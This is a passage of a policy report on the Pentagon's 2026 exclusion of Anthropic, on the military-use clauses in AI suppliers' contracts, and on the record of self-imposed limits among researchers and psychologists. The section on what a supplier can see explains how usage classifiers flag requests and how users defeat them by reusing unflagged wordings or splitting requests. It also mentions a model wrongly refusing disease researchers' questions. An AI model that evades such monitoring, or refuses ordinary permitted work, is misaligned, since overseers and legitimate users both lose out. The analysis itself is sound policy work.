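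Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside military work. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon (Huamani 2026, *Judge*). The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems.

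### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon had based its designation on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate what the government buys, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain* (2026) explains.

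Judge Rita Lin in California heard the challenge under section 3252 and in March temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Michael called her decision "a disgrace", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a fair process before acting. She also found that Hegseth had misapplied section 3252. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Much of the memo depended on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude after deployment, which the government's lawyers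 had largely abandoned by then. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model, which left only the complaint that the Pentagon couldn't trust the company. Lin didn't believe that the Pentagon feared sabotage, because it kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic straight after designating it.

The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge under the 2018 act, upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the reasoning. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and held that the act doesn't require the supplier to intend harm. It relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had told the Pentagon that a possible operation would break its terms.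 The Pentagon said lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the act did require malicious intent.

The evidence was weaker than it sounds. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using ordinary commercial Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei had said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation. That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's account, unless Anthropic was only explaining what its terms covered.

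The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought it was punishing a critic, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not to the company's public campaigning. If the D.C. Circuit is right, a supplier can argue publicly that AI shouldn't select targets, but it risks exclusion from defence work if it insists on putting that into a contract.

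On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's permanent injunction blocks the designation under section 3252, but the designation under the 2018 act remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) therefore advises defence contractors to keep treating the exclusion as binding.

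### The government's case

The government makes a good argument that elected leaders and their appointees, rather than suppliers, should decide how the country fights, within the law. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. A rifle maker doesn't choose which hills the infantry may attack. Commanders would also find it hard to plan around a tool whose maker might have to interpret a rule in the middle of a battle. And a company can change its limits for commercial reasons without asking anyone.

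Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company that won't sell its product for one purpose isn't vetoing that purpose if the customer can buy the same thing elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. "Veto" would be fairer if Claude could do something no other model could, or if every leading supplier insisted on the same limit.

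The government's argument is weaker against the exclusion of autonomous weapons, because Anthropic based that exclusion mainly on reliability. Manufacturers routinely judge which uses their products are reliable enough for. A company that refuses to rate its ladder for two people isn't interfering with the fire brigade's operations, and a model's maker usually knows its failures better than the buyer does. An exclusion based on reliability should also lapse once the model is reliable enough.

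The argument that elected representatives should decide is stronger against the exclusion of mass surveillance. Anthropic thought the law permitted too much, and substituted its own judgement for what legislators had decided or neglected to decide. Many people will be glad it did, but they might dislike the next company's reasons for doing the same. No legislature voted for the "any lawful use" clause either, though. Hegseth, an appointed official, imposed it by memo. If elected representatives should settle the matter, Congress is the obvious place to do it.

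### What the contracts forbid

The published terms differ most in whether they ban specific uses or only uses that are already illegal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses of its contract with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The Google row relies on Fortune's account of the terms that several companies have accepted.

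| Supplier | What it bars | Does this go beyond existing law? | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until the Pentagon cancelled its contracts | Lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Yes, in both cases | The Pentagon. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude |
| OpenAI, on weapons | Independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No | OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff, up to a point |
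| OpenAI, on other high-stakes decisions | Taking over decisions that already need a person's approval | No | The same |
| OpenAI, on surveillance, since 2 March | Deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers | Probably, for bought data | The same |
| Google | Nothing that the law allows, in Fortune's account | No | Unclear |

The Google row is the least certain. Fortune lists both Google and OpenAI among the companies that accepted "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI's contract contains further clauses. Google's April 2026 agreement, which Alexander Turner had campaigned against inside the company, may contain some too.

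OpenAI's weapons clause is weaker than it looks. It applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels" of human judgement is looser than control, so a Pentagon lawyer could reasonably conclude that no policy requires human control over a particular weapon and that the clause doesn't apply to it.

OpenAI also claims that the contract protects against future changes to laws and policies because it refers to them "as they exist today". Howard and Versweyveld (2026) disagree in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* They read "all lawful purposes" as whatever is lawful when the Pentagon uses the model. When someone questioned OpenAI's claim, Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signing. Howard and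 Versweyveld reply that the published wording doesn't achieve this.

They cite several Supreme Court cases. In one, a railway had given a couple named Mottley free passes for life in 1871 to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the court held that the railway no longer had to honour them. In another, *Winstar* (1996), savings banks had signed agreements that required them to comply with all applicable statutes. The court read this as a duty to obey the law as it changed. Lawyers who want a contract to keep applying the law as it stood at signing write an explicit "freezing clause". These clauses appear mostly in international investment agreements, and OpenAI has not published one. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that such a clause would bind the US government anyway.

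*Winstar* supports their reading well, but the *Mottley* case doesn't quite fit, because there a new law prohibited what the railway had promised. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy on autonomous weapons, it could still legally keep a stricter promise to OpenAI. A supplier can therefore hold a customer to more than the law requires, but OpenAI tied the Pentagon's promise to the law and to Pentagon policy. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI whom Howard and Versweyveld quote, makes the most practical objection, that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it likes without waiting for Congress.

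The best evidence for OpenAI's reading is that the contract cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests that the parties had that version in mind. But the sentence citing the directive is about testing autonomous systems before deployment. Even if a court treated the 2023 version as binding, that sentence would preserve a duty to test, not a duty to keep a person in control.

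A better clause would set a limit without referring to the law, such as that the model will not select a target for attack unless a person has approved that target. The Pentagon could then loosen its policy without loosening the contract. Anthropic's two exclusions worked this way, which is presumably why the Pentagon wanted them removed.

OpenAI's amendment of 2 March comes closer to this. It bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased personal data, which the government can currently buy without a warrant. Because it opens with "consistent with applicable laws", a lawyer could still argue that it adds nothing to existing law, but then the mention of purchased data would be pointless. A clearer weakness is that it covers only intentional surveillance, so it doesn't address one of Anthropic's worries, that a model would gather more than its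 user intended. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before they could use OpenAI's services. A limit on who may use the services is much easier to check than a limit on what they may be used for.

The amendment did not change the weapons clause. In its July 2026 principles, OpenAI again listed its exclusions but described the weapons one as covering the direction of autonomous weapons, without the condition about law and policy. Unless the parties have rewritten the clause since February, OpenAI publicly describes a broader exclusion than its contract contains.

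### What a supplier can see

OpenAI says it is confident that its contract can't lead to autonomous weapons, and it relies partly on technical controls to prevent them. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so they run in data centres and not on a drone or a soldier's laptop. OpenAI decides which safeguards apply and runs the classifiers. It considers this better than the approach of suppliers that have weakened their technical safeguards and rely mainly on usage policies.

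Under cloud-only deployment, the model runs in a data centre, so it can't steer a drone through the last seconds of an attack if the drone has lost its radio link. OpenAI claims that fully autonomous weapons would require a model on the device itself, but that isn't true of every weapon. A model in a data centre could pick a building from a list, and an ordinary program could send the coordinates to a cruise missile without anyone checking them. The missile would need no link after launch. Cloud-only deployment therefore rules out some autonomous weapons, but it doesn't guarantee that a person chooses the targets.

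Running a model in the cloud also doesn't guarantee that the supplier can see how it is used. Claude reached classified users through a cloud too, but Anthropic couldn't directly see what they did with it. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores, and the software that produced them couldn't block anything. For this reason, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the company's usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". A classified network is separate from the internet, so a supplier's ordinary staff can't log in to look at the records. If OpenAI can run and update its own classifiers there, and its cleared staff can read the results, its arrangement has a considerable advantage over Anthropic's.

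A classifier of this kind is usually a second model that reads users' requests, the main model's answers, or both, and estimates how likely it is that somebody is breaking a rule. Above a set threshold, it can block the answer or alert a person. It can judge only the text, so if an officer asks for 40 sites in order of military value, the request looks the same whether a team of lawyers will spend a week on the list or a program will send it straight to a missile battery. Transformer reported an anonymous objection that a classifier can't tell whether a person has reviewed a strike, and for most requests that is right. To find out, the supplier would have to see the system that receives the answer.

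Mass surveillance is easier to detect because it involves so many requests. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who puts more weight on technical safeguards than on contract wording, argues that a safeguard against it needn't be perfect, and his argument works well here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier flags 1% of ordinary intelligence requests and 5% of requests that help to monitor Americans. A single flag is weak evidence, but a unit that sends 10,000 ordinary requests a month will produce about 100 flags, give or take 20, while a unit that sends 10,000 surveillance requests will produce about 500, far more than chance would explain.

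| Unit's 10,000 requests in a month | Expected flags |
|---|---|
| All ordinary | 100 |
| One in ten for surveillance | 140 |
| All for surveillance | 500 |

A unit that mixes surveillance with other work is harder to catch, because 140 flags might only mean that it has started a new project. The calculation also assumes that each surveillance request has an independent 5% chance of being flagged. If an analyst finds a wording that the classifier never flags, she can reuse it 10,000 times, and making more requests no longer raises the chance of detection. The classifier may also be unable to tell whether a phone number belongs to an American. The supplier still has many chances to notice a surveillance programme, but it may have only one chance to notice a single unlawful strike, and at the same 5% rate it would miss 19 out of 20 such strikes.

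Barak is therefore right about surveillance, at least if the supplier runs the classifier and somebody reads the results. His argument is weaker if it is meant to cover weapons. The contract's wording matters in both cases, because a company that finds 500 flags needs a clause that the flagged uses violate. If the contract allows "all lawful purposes" and sets no other limit, the supplier would have to show that the surveillance was illegal.

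Suppliers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and it will still refuse them on a classified network where the supplier can't see how it is used. But users can often get round a refusal by rephrasing a request or breaking it into harmless-looking parts, and a model also refuses things it shouldn't, as the disease researchers found. The Pentagon has more reason to dislike this control than any other. According to Mondaq, the D.C. Circuit's majority thought that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even though the company can't reach the model after deployment.

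### Staff with security clearances

A person might detect some of what a classifier can't. OpenAI's agreement provides for engineers with security clearances to work alongside the military, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". Such a researcher could learn which programs receive the model's output and whether anybody reads a target list before a strike.

A supplier's employee with a security clearance would see only part of what the military does with the model. A clearance doesn't let her see everything at that level of secrecy, because she also needs a work-related reason. If OpenAI's engineers help one command with logistics, they won't necessarily hear that another command uses the same model to plan strikes. People who want to hide a use from the supplier can leave its staff out of the project.

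Reporting what she finds is also difficult. She can't tell a journalist, and she can tell her chief executive the details only if he has the clearance and the need to know. She could go to cleared managers, an inspector general (a government agency's internal watchdog) or the congressional committees that oversee the military, but they would have to be willing to act. She may also be reluctant to report a breach, because her employer sells the model and she may like the officers she works with. She is still useful, because she is likely to notice careless breaches, in which a busy unit connects the model to something nobody had thought about, and these may well outnumber deliberate ones.

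A contract could make her work much easier by including a right of inspection that doesn't involve reading secrets. The Pentagon could give the supplier's cleared staff a current list of every system that sends data to the model or receives its answers, with a short description of each. A link to a missile battery's control system would stand out on that list without anyone having to reveal a target. The clauses OpenAI has published contain no such right.

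Before accepting this role, a researcher can therefore ask the company whether the limit would survive a change in Pentagon policy, whether she will see the list of connected systems, and who she may report a breach to. If nobody can answer the last question, she should assume that her presence will reassure people without protecting anyone.

### What happens after a breach

A supplier that discovers a breach can complain, withdraw the model or sue. OpenAI says that it, like any party, could end its contract, but that it doesn't expect to need to. Withdrawal is probably a supplier's strongest threat, particularly in the first weeks, before the customer has moved to a replacement. But the government may not let the supplier leave at once. The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, while the department barred other contractors from using the model, according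 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Hegseth had also considered forcing the company to supply its model.

A lawsuit would probably come too late to prevent a breach. When the government breaks a contract, American courts generally award the contractor money and seldom order the government to carry the contract out. The supplier would also have to prove the breach from classified records that the government holds. Judges are cautious about such cases during a war. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend Anthropic's designation after weighing the financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during "an active military conflict".

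The D.C. Circuit's September ruling also makes strong technical controls riskier for the supplier, because the better a supplier can enforce its limit, the more easily a hostile secretary of defence could call it a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. According to the National Law Review, the 2018 act covers a supplier's potential to deny or limit functions that the government thinks it needs. That fairly describes a classifier that blocks forbidden requests and that OpenAI controls and can update.

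The Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's controls, so OpenAI seems safe for now. But its safety depends on staying on good terms with the department, and it would need protection most if they fell out over a breach. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar point when they asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. They wrote that no company can keep a promise of safety "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* lists Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, among them.

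Lin's ruling gives suppliers more protection because it bars the government from punishing a company for criticising its policy. But she also noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, so it could still buy a model without limits from another company even if Anthropic won completely.

### What Congress might write into law

A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. If "all lawful purposes" means whatever is lawful at the time of use, as Howard and Versweyveld argue, Congress could also narrow all the existing contracts at once by making a use illegal. A ban on selecting targets without a person's approval would apply to Google's agreement from the day the ban took effect, and no supplier would have to negotiate for it or risk a designation. Under the same reading, a later Congress could widen the contracts again.

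Congress has not yet done this. Senator Mark Kelly's two bills were still pending in late November, and campaigners have only requested a human-in-the-loop requirement that would build on Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposal. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but they are not law. Such rules would most likely pass as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which sets military policy and has passed every year for half a century. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) asks for "robust guardrails" in the fiscal 2027 act to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations.

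The House passed its version of that act in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved another version by 18 to 9, but a vote to begin debate on it failed in the full Senate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Democrats blocked it in protest at the war with Iran, not because of AI. Staff from the two armed services committees then began to negotiate a compromise. The Senate version would also authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, much like the one Hegseth has announced, so the act could give autonomous weapons a firmer legal basis whether or not it limits them.

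Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December the negotiators had agreed to include restrictions on chip sales to China. They had not yet released the final text, but people familiar with the talks expected it within days. It is uncertain whether any rules on military AI will survive the negotiations.

The wording of those rules will matter as much as it does in a contract. A law that only says people should exercise appropriate judgement would change very little, because the Pentagon already uses that loose standard. A rule that forbids the Pentagon to spend money on any system that attacks a person without somebody's approval would be much stronger, because officials who spend money illegally can lose their jobs or face prosecution. The rule would also need to define approval, or an officer who clicks through 50 targets in five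 minutes would satisfy it. Regular reports to Congress on which systems select targets would let somebody outside the Pentagon check whether it follows the rule.

Even a well-written statute depends on the executive obeying it. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the administration has responded to parts of last year's defence act by refusing to follow them or by denying that Congress can limit its power. Congress can withhold money, summon officials and, in an extreme case, impeach them, but it can't send anyone to switch off a weapon.

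Democrats, who won both chambers in November, may be more willing to do so. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has said that its Democrats will make Pentagon oversight their top priority and examine the department's contracts with private companies. If Congress doesn't pass a defence act by 3 January 2027, both versions will expire and Democratic-led committees will start again.

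## Have researchers and other professions kept to limits they set themselves?

Researchers can limit their own work without waiting for Congress or a contract, by signing a pledge or by joining a company or university that has promised to stay out of weapons. These promises have a poor record at AI companies and a somewhat better one elsewhere. Google and OpenAI both deleted theirs. The American Psychological Association now has a strict rule on interrogations, but it adopted the rule only after spending ten years helping the Pentagon avoid one. Most of the rules that lasted were precise, and people outside the organisation could detect breaches and penalise them.

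### What researchers say they would refuse

Researchers seem to object to particular uses of their work more than to the military itself. In autumn 2019, 524 machine-learning researchers who had published at the field's leading conferences answered a survey sent to 3,030 people. Of those who replied, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on logistics algorithms for the military.

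*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a spring 2020 survey that put similar questions to people with AI skills at American companies. Of the roughly 4,000 people contacted, 160 responded. Among those who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, nearly 40% felt neutral and fewer than a quarter felt negative.

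They also ran an experiment in which each person read about one imaginary contract. Eighteen of 21 people were willing to work on predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, compared with only 8 of 19 for making American soldiers more effective in battle with augmented-reality headsets. Because the groups were small, the true figure for the headsets could be anywhere from about 20% to 67%. But the difference between relief and combat projects was statistically significant when the researchers pooled the American and international versions of each.

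The survey also found some support for two of the limits researchers have proposed. A majority of respondents said they would be more willing to take part if the money were only for basic research, and just over 40% if the project were defensive. The Pentagon's own ethical principles, adopted that February, made less difference. Two thirds of respondents were not at all familiar with them, and more than half said the principles did not change their willingness. CSET, the Georgetown centre that ran the survey, later compared it with another survey and found that most technology workers in both were comfortable with Pentagon projects, though their views depended on the end use.

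Respondents answered these surveys before ChatGPT, the war in Ukraine and the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent survey with 4,260 usable responses, but they date from June and July 2024. Respondents wanted more government money for AI in health care and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. Two thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. Respondents were not asked what they would refuse to build, and 77% of them worked in universities or research organisations, where military contracts are easier to avoid than at a company that sells the same model to all its customers.

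Managers seem less troubled. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, a law thesis finished in February 2023, Andrew Bowne surveyed and interviewed people who make business decisions at AI firms. Nobody in the study called ethics a deal-breaker. The thesis concludes that these firms find the Pentagon an attractive customer and that its procurement rules are among the biggest obstacles to working with it. Bowne was serving in the US military when he did the research, which may have affected who agreed to talk to him and how frankly they spoke.

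The limit on nuclear weapons has the broadest support, including among people who might have to apply it. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology of current and former American national security officials and other professionals, found that 96% agreed that people, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. It also found that 89% thought AI should not autonomously control nuclear command and control. The institute points out that respondents strongly supported mandatory regulation when answering anonymously, but that this support has led to few public calls for it.

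AI researchers show a similar gap between what they tell a survey and what they do. In a 2019 survey, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. At that rate, about 190 of the roughly 600 Google employees who opposed classified work in April 2026 would have resigned or threatened to. Alex Turner, who did resign, knew of only one other person who left over Google's deal. The comparison is rough, because the deal covered general access to a model, not a weapon, and some people may have threatened to resign in private. Still, it is much easier to tell a survey you would resign than to leave a job at Google.

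### The 2018 pledge

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published the best-known promise by AI researchers, a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons. Signers promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. They made the promise because no laws against such weapons existed, and they asked governments to pass some. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and more than 5,200 people have signed, including its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

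The pledge is fairly clear about weapons engineering. An engineer who writes the software that lets a drone choose its own target has broken it. But it is much less clear about a researcher who improves a general-purpose model that her employer sells to a military with few restrictions. Turner thinks staying in such a job looks a lot like supporting the development of autonomous weapons. A signer could reply that a contract's failure to prohibit a weapon doesn't mean she supports it. Both readings are defensible, and the pledge has no committee to choose between them.

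Nobody can enforce the pledge either. The institute can't fine signers, take away their degrees or stop them from publishing, and it couldn't see inside a classified project to investigate it. The physicists' pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative also had no enforcement body, but it concerned one named programme, so signers at least knew when they were breaking it.

Turner suggests that signers in this position should explain publicly why staying is consistent with the pledge, withdraw from it and give their reasons, or resign. This would be an easy improvement. If signers had pledged to make such a statement every year, the public would now know how those at Google interpret the pledge.

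### Google's principles and OpenAI's ban

A company's promise can be more effective than an individual's because it covers everyone who works there, but it is also easier to delete. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised that DeepMind's technology would never be used for military purposes. In June 2018, after the revolt over Project Maven, Google published AI principles for the whole company. These listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms.

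The principles affected some decisions. That October, Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10bn, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. But Google had also said in them that it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, and in December 2022 it won a share of the Pentagon's next big cloud contract. This was consistent with the principles' wording, because a cloud service has many uses and its main purpose is not to injure anyone.

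On 4 February 2025, Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Under the new principles, it instead judges whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable harms. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the company had always weighed benefits against harms. Turner answers that a principle is something you commit to beforehand, so that you can't talk yourself out of it later. Turner is right that this was a change. An employee who could once object that a targeting contract was on the prohibited list now has to argue that its harms are too great, usually with people who know more about the contract and want to sign it.

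Hassabis has given a better argument against fixed limits elsewhere. He thinks it unrealistic to draw them years in advance, because you will probably draw them in the wrong places. Google's experience partly supports this. In 2018 its staff were worried about software that classified drone footage, and nobody was selling a model that could summarise intelligence, write code and rank targets. The word "principal" in Google's principles suited the drone software much better than it suits such a model. But Google could have revised the limit instead of removing it.

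Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies forbade using its models for "military and warfare" and, separately, for developing weapons. It then dropped the words "military and warfare" but kept a rule against using its services to develop or use weapons or to harm people. OpenAI said that it wanted simpler, more universal rules, and that some national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, fitted its mission. The Intercept, an American news site, noticed the change within days, but the company suffered no obvious consequences.

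OpenAI had a sensible reason for the new rule, since the old wording would have barred an army hospital from translating leaflets as well as a general from planning an attack. But the company kept expanding its military work. It announced its anti-drone project with Anduril that December, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200m in June 2025, and agreed to classified work in February 2026, about 25 months after it dropped its ban on military use. Each step was small enough to defend by comparison with the one before. A researcher who joined in 2023 because of the ban would have had to decide for herself at which step to leave.

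### Turner's campaign inside Google DeepMind

Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind when he tried to get the company to keep its commitment on autonomous weapons. His essay about the attempt is unusually detailed, but it gives only his side. He does not quote private conversations without permission, and he concedes that readers can't check his descriptions of them. He presents the people he criticises mainly through their recorded remarks, public actions and published interviews.

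He began in January 2026 by objecting to Google's sale of cloud services to the US immigration authorities. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February, he turned to trying to stop Google from accepting the same terms. He reasoned that Google wouldn't care if 100 research engineers resigned, but would care about losing a few people who were hard to replace. He also thought a large group would be fragile, since the company could offer its senior members bonuses and the others would start to doubt that anyone else would leave. So he concentrated on Jeff Dean. About 250 colleagues signed his petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed their limits.

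Dean did take a public position in March, when he signed a legal brief Turner had sent him that supported Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times then reported that the brief had added to some officials' doubts about Google, which they remembered for leaving Maven. Eight years after the Maven protest, these officials still trusted Google less because of it. That may not be entirely what the protesters wanted, because a company that wants such a contract now has a reason to show that its staff can't stop it.

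Turner spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon, with two limits. Google's AI would not be part of any system that selects and attacks targets without appropriate human control over each attack, and it would not turn bulk data into intelligence on people not already under investigation. Logistics, research and defences against incoming munitions would be exempt. An auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal memos justifying the customer's intended uses, and decline any use that broke either limit.

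Turner expected people inside Google to resist oversight, so he designed it to be hard to remove quietly. A review body of seven senior staff, two of them from the cloud business, would advise the chief scientist and the chief executive. It could delay a contract by up to ten days but could not block one, because Turner was trying to write something Google might accept. Google would have to send all its AI employees a yearly report of every case in which it had overruled the body. Before abolishing the body, it would have to disclose any unresolved breaches.

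Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. By Turner's account, they never gave him an assessment. Google signed later that month, on terms that discourage autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but don't let it veto any lawful use. Turner resigned. He declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team, and months later he was unemployed.

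Turner had also looked for help outside the company. In February he attended a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris. Its best-known leader is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. From the stage, Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" and said the association would probably poll its members on whether to take a position. Turner paid $75 to join so that he could vote. The poll never took place, and the association made no statement. Its interim director gave him several reasons, including that Anthropic had already announced it would not give in. The association was well placed to apply outside pressure, but it had no procedure for deciding anything within two days, and it did not act in the two months that followed.

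Turner concludes that Dean probably never threatened to resign, because the contract would otherwise contain at least one binding limit. He admits that this is a guess, and it is a weak one. Dean may have pushed hard and lost, because the Pentagon was refusing such limits from everyone and Google wanted the contract. The essay is better evidence for the narrower point that the contract had no binding limit on autonomous weapons even though several signers of the pledge worked at Google, two of them among its most senior scientists.

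Google's internal checks could still stop some work. In February 2026 it withdrew from the Pentagon's $100m drone-swarm challenge after its proposal had been accepted. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg News saw records that refer to an ethics review. A reviewer can see what a drone swarm is for, but not what a military will use Gemini for under a contract that doesn't list the purposes. A company may therefore turn down an obvious weapon and still supply a model that helps choose targets.

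Other employees have tried to act in larger groups. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) describes two February letters from coalitions of workers, including people at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, urging their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands as Anthropic had. According to The Next Web (2026), the organisers of Google's April letter promised to continue until the company "draws clear, enforceable lines". In early May, Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that the staff's leverage now looked limited. A day later, Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that staff in Britain had begun trying to form the first union at a frontier AI company. A union could help with the weakness Turner identified,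 because its members can decide together and the company can't easily buy them off one at a time.

### Psychologists and interrogation

Psychologists, unlike AI researchers, have a professional association with an ethics code. The American Psychological Association can expel members who break the code, and many state licensing boards use it too. For ten years, the code and its enforcement did very little to restrain psychologists who advised on interrogations.

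After the attacks of September 2001, military psychologists began advising interrogators at Guantánamo Bay and other American detention sites. In 2005 the American Psychological Association set up a task force to decide whether this was ethical. Six of its nine voting members worked or had worked for the military or intelligence agencies. The task force concluded that psychologists could properly advise on interrogations, and that their presence would help keep interrogations safe, legal, ethical and effective. People make much the same argument about military AI, saying that experts who take part can keep the work within bounds.

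By contrast, in 2006 the American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association told their members not to take part directly in interrogations. The Pentagon responded that it would prefer psychologists to psychiatrists as advisers.

Many psychologists objected to their association's position. In 2008 they forced a referendum, in which 59% voted that members should not work at sites that violated international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked for the detainees or for an independent human rights group. The association treated the result as policy that its ethics committee couldn't enforce. In 2013 it closed, without charges, a complaint against a psychologist who had taken part in interrogations at Guantánamo.

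The American Psychological Association changed its position on interrogations because an outsider got to see its records. After the journalist James Risen alleged that its officials had worked with the government on interrogation policy, the association hired a lawyer, David Hoffman, to investigate. In July 2015 he reported that its ethics director and others had colluded with Pentagon officials to keep its guidelines from restricting psychologists more than the Pentagon's own rules did. The next month, the association's council voted 157 to 1 to bar members from taking part in national security interrogations. Some of the people Hoffman criticised rejected his findings and sued for defamation.

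The new rule is much more precise than the 2005 guidelines. A psychologist may not conduct, supervise or assist a national security interrogation for a military or intelligence agency, or be in the room during one. She may still advise on general policy for humane questioning if her advice doesn't relate to a specific interrogation. A safety researcher who works on general rules for weapons but not on the specification for a particular patrol boat draws the same distinction.

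By the end of 2015, the Pentagon had sharply reduced psychologists' work with detainees at Guantánamo. In 2018 the American Psychological Association's council rejected a proposal to let military psychologists treat detainees there again. The association's limit on this work changed what the Pentagon did and survived at least one attempt to loosen it.

The association's ban came too late to affect most of the abuse, though. The CIA had ended its harsh interrogation programme years earlier, and the two psychologists who designed it, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, were not members when the ban was adopted. The case suggests that the power to punish isn't enough if the people who hold it are close to the customer. A professional body for AI researchers could fail in the same way if researchers with Pentagon contracts wrote its rules on military work.

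### A boycott in Korea and civilian clauses in Germany

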